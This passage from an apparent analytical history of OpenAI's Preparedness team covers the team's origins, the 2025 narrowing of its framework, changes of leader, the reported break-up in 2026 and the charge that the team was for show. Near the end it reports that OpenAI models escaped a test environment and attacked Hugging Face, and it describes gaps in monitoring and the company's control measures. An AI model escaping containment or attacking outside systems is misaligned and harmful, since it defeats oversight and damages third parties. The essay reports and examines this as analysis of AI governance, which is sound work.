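The July pledges and the British request do not seem enough on their own to explain the creation of Preparedness. The same seven companies made the pledges and answered Donelan, but none of the other six is known to have announced a comparable team that autumn.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind were working on tests for similar dangers without announcing a team like Preparedness. Microsoft had its own red team but relied on OpenAI for its scaling policy. There is little sign that Meta, Amazon or Inflection had a dedicated group for catastrophic risks.

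Written policies spread much further. By December 2025 all of the seven companies except Inflection had published one, although Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did so only after promising to at the Seoul summit. The companies therefore came to resemble each other more in their documents than in how they were organised. The theory of coercive pressure roughly predicts this, because governments had asked for tests, reports and policies but left staffing to the companies.

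This comparison covers only seven companies, and they differed in important ways. Amazon's business did not depend on having the most capable model, and Meta was giving away the weights of advanced models, which made some of the safeguards in these policies impossible to apply. Outside pressure might produce a team only in a company that already has worried staff and expects to build dangerous models. The comparison is therefore evidence against the idea that outside pressure was enough by itself, but it does not show whether OpenAI would have acted without that pressure.

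OpenAI also had a habit of creating named teams. It organised Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness within about seven months of releasing GPT-4. It later dissolved Superalignment, and then a newer team that worked on readiness for artificial general intelligence. Google DeepMind faced the same questions and gave the work to existing researchers, so OpenAI's choice to announce a separate team probably reflects how it organises itself more than government pressure.

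### Causes inside OpenAI

Madry was working at OpenAI months before the announcement, before Anthropic published its policy and Donelan wrote to the companies. OpenAI therefore did not have to find a leader in the 37 days between Anthropic's publication and the announcement. But this does not show when the company decided to create the team. Madry was known for research on making machine learning reliable, and OpenAI could have hired him for that and given him the new job later.

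No known court record, book or former employee's account shows when OpenAI decided to create the team. The testimony about safety reviews in Musk's lawsuit concerns the Deployment Safety Board and its successors. The closest thing to an inside account is leopold's recruitment post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which named two early members, Tejal and Kevin, alongside Madry. The team therefore had at least a few members when OpenAI announced it. The post described the work as preparing for artificial general intelligence and working out "what protective measures we need". It did not mention the White House, the summit or any other government demand. But leopold was writing for readers who cared about catastrophic risk, and would have had little reason to mention pledges that most of them thought too weak.

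OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 is stronger evidence, though circumstantial. By March 2023 the company knew that it had relied on short-term outside testers, that the Alignment Research Center had been unable to train the model further, and that the Deployment Safety Board had no say over development. Preparedness and its framework addressed all three weaknesses, and OpenAI had reason to fix them before any senator asked about them. However, Anthropic's policy had already addressed the last two when OpenAI wrote its own, so OpenAI may have recognised the problems itself and learned some of the solutions from a competitor.

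OpenAI's most common explanation for creating the team was the expected progress of the models. Mądry told the Senate's AI forum that much of the company's understanding of safety came from "iterative deployment", releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems and learning from the misuse that follows. This is a reasonable way to learn about common, minor harms such as chatbot-written spam, which OpenAI can study to improve its filters, but a terrible way to learn about biological weapons, since the first case could kill thousands of people. A company that expected such capabilities within a few models needed people to forecast them, regardless of what governments wanted.

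Preparedness was also supposed to search for "unknown unknowns", dangers that OpenAI did not yet know to track. The July pledges contained nothing like this, and a company that only wanted to meet outside demands would have had little use for it. Still, model progress explains why OpenAI wanted such a team in 2023 better than it explains why OpenAI announced one in the last week of October, since the models were advancing all year while the summit had a fixed date.

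Inside and outside causes are harder to separate for the staff who wanted this work. Paul Christiano, an adviser to the British taskforce, had worked at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 and advised Anthropic. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind read the same papers and sometimes wrote them together. DiMaggio and Powell would count this as professional pressure, even though it reached OpenAI partly through its own employees. That pressure explains why companies worried about the same few dangers even when they had not copied each other's organisation charts.

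### The team and its framework from 2024 to 2026

Events after the summit and the first pledges offer a further test. If outside pressure was keeping the team and its policy in place, OpenAI should have changed them as that pressure eased or turned into legal requirements.

Madry led Preparedness for about nine months. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the company had moved him to another role in its research organisation. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024 but later left the post without a public announcement from OpenAI. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, the news came from Candela's LinkedIn page, where he wrote that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team and was writing code again after 11 years.

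By the end of 2025 the company was looking for another leader, and Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’* (2025) put the salary at $550,000. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, for the post. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quoted his first public assessment of the job, which was that there was "a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it."

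#### The 2025 revision

The framework outlasted its leaders, but OpenAI changed what it covered. In April 2025 the company limited its "tracked categories", the risks with thresholds that require action, to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk now had to meet five conditions. The harm from AI had to be plausible, severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), impossible to cause with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI also had to be able to measure the relevant capability.

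Persuasion did not meet this test because a campaign of persuasive messages usually works slowly and leaves time for an answer, whereas a new pathogen could kill thousands of people before anyone responded. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion needed solutions across society, and said it would deal with the rest through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. The argument is coherent, but it depends on the threshold the company chose. In 2023 OpenAI had considered a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest a critical risk.

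The same revision moved autonomous replication, along with nuclear and radiological threats, to a list of "research categories". OpenAI would keep studying these, but it set no thresholds for them. It thought the ways a self-copying model could cause severe harm were not yet well enough understood, and that much of the necessary work on nuclear weapons required classified information.

These demotions did not follow governments' wishes. OpenAI had listed persuasion without a request from the White House, so the company may simply have changed its mind about including it. But three months after Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, OpenAI also demoted self-replication and radiological threats, which were on the White House's red-teaming list. The July pledges did not require thresholds, so OpenAI probably broke no promise. Still, if government pressure was why OpenAI listed these risks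 in 2023, that pressure was not enough to keep them on the list.

#### The effect of binding rules

Binding rules, by contrast, led OpenAI to cover persuasion again, under the name "harmful manipulation", about a year after removing it from its own framework. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices met California's SB 53 and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The document covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, CBRN threats and loss of control.

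This is the clearest example of coercive pressure in this history, and it shows how narrow the effect of a legal demand can be. OpenAI wrote a second document for the regulators instead of restoring persuasion to its tracked categories, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. A company under legal pressure to cover a subject will cover it, but may do so separately from the rules that determine whether it can release a model.

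#### The reported break-up of the team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to Constantin's account of the report, *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI was preparing to go public and called the change streamlining. IT之家's Chinese account of the same report, *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), said Scandinaro would study the effects of self-improving AI.

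An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin noted that the Financial Times had described much the same arrangement and had not withdrawn its story. The company and the newspaper disagree about whether to call this arrangement a team.

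The central feature of the October 2023 announcement was one group, under one leader, covering all the catastrophic risks. That arrangement seems to have ended, although the policy survived. SB 53 may help to explain the difference, because it requires OpenAI to have a framework but lets it organise its staff as it likes. The work may also have grown too large for one group. Either explanation suggests that the separate team was a choice OpenAI was free to reverse.

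### The charge that the team was for show

Some people suspected from the beginning that Preparedness was mainly for appearances. In a 2023 reply to leopold, one reader warned of "safety-washing", in which a company has already decided what to do and its safety team is "just along for the ride". The reader argued that safety staff who couldn't slow the company down were in effect part of its marketing. The reader also addressed the objection that competitors would carry on, arguing that if OpenAI publicly stopped and invited auditors to check, its competitors' investors, employees and governments would press them to stop too.

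Meyer and Rowan ask whether an organization's formal structure affects its daily work, which is a better way to test the charge than guessing at motives. A team decoupled from that work would produce reports that changed nothing, and its company would avoid inspections that might reveal this.

#### Evidence for the charge

OpenAI announced the team before it had a policy and when it had only a handful of staff, but this proves little because new teams often start that way. The frequent changes of leader are more worrying, since a company that depended on the team's judgement would presumably have tried harder to keep a leader in place.

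The rules also left the company a great deal of freedom. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leaders could reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, though a committee of the board oversaw their decisions. Outside testing depended on OpenAI deciding that a model warranted it and that suitable testers were available. The company could also relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change, to remain more careful than the competitor, and to make the change only if it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it did.

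For more than a year, the thresholds also did little to constrain OpenAI. In April 2025 it wrote that, in its tests so far, even its most advanced models without safeguards had not been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. During that time, a policy that was only for show would have looked much the same as one that was ready to stop a dangerous model.

The worst evidence came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company had not monitored every run in which models used tools. Its monitoring had focused on internal use of its best models and on their main training runs, which it thought were riskier.

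This resembles decoupling, because OpenAI had elaborate rules about dangerous cyber capabilities while some of the work that could cause harm lacked the monitoring it needed. It could equally be an ordinary mistake about where the danger lay, which a company can make even if it takes safety seriously. But an escape from a test environment is close to the sort of accident Altman had described to the Senate in 2023, so OpenAI could hardly call the danger unforeseeable.

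#### Evidence against the charge

On 7 August 2026 the framework began to restrict OpenAI's own work. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended its monitoring and promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required the slowdown.

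Eleven days later OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, so a run that cost $10 million would need about $2 million more to monitor. If the monitoring system raised its most serious alarm, staff were expected to pause the run unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. These measures are expensive and directly affect daily work, and a company that kept its safety rules only for appearances would have found a cheaper way to interpret them.

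The framework only partly explains the slowdown. OpenAI attributed it to the attack on Hugging Face as well as to the findings about Astra, and stopped some of its riskier work immediately after the attack. It might have paused some of its training without any framework. Announcing that a forthcoming model might be too good at hacking also had some commercial benefit, because the announcement may appeal to customers who want a capable model.

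OpenAI also followed its written rules rather loosely. The 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements and let some training and testing of Astra continue. It could argue that it had not yet confirmed the critical rating, or that the new requirements were the safeguards the framework called for. But it had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level, and on 18 August it still described an update as a future step. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the critical level.

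The charge therefore looks too strong in its simplest form. By August 2026 the policy Preparedness wrote was delaying valuable work at OpenAI, and the company had publicly explained why. The evidence from the first year or so is weaker, because no model had come close enough to a threshold to test whether the company would follow the policy. A milder version of the charge still holds, which is that OpenAI wrote the rules, interpreted them when they became inconvenient and could change them afterwards.

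If the Financial Times was right about the date, OpenAI invoked the framework about a week after splitting up the team responsible for it. The staff who tested Astra may have been the same people in different departments, so this does not show that the team had been unnecessary. Constantin was concerned that "no single team now holds the whole picture", which the Astra tests could not measure. A cyber specialist can judge whether a model can break into a network, and a biologist can judge whether it can help with a virus, but someone still has to notice if a model that is only moderately dangerous in each field could steal a laboratory's data and use it to design a weapon.
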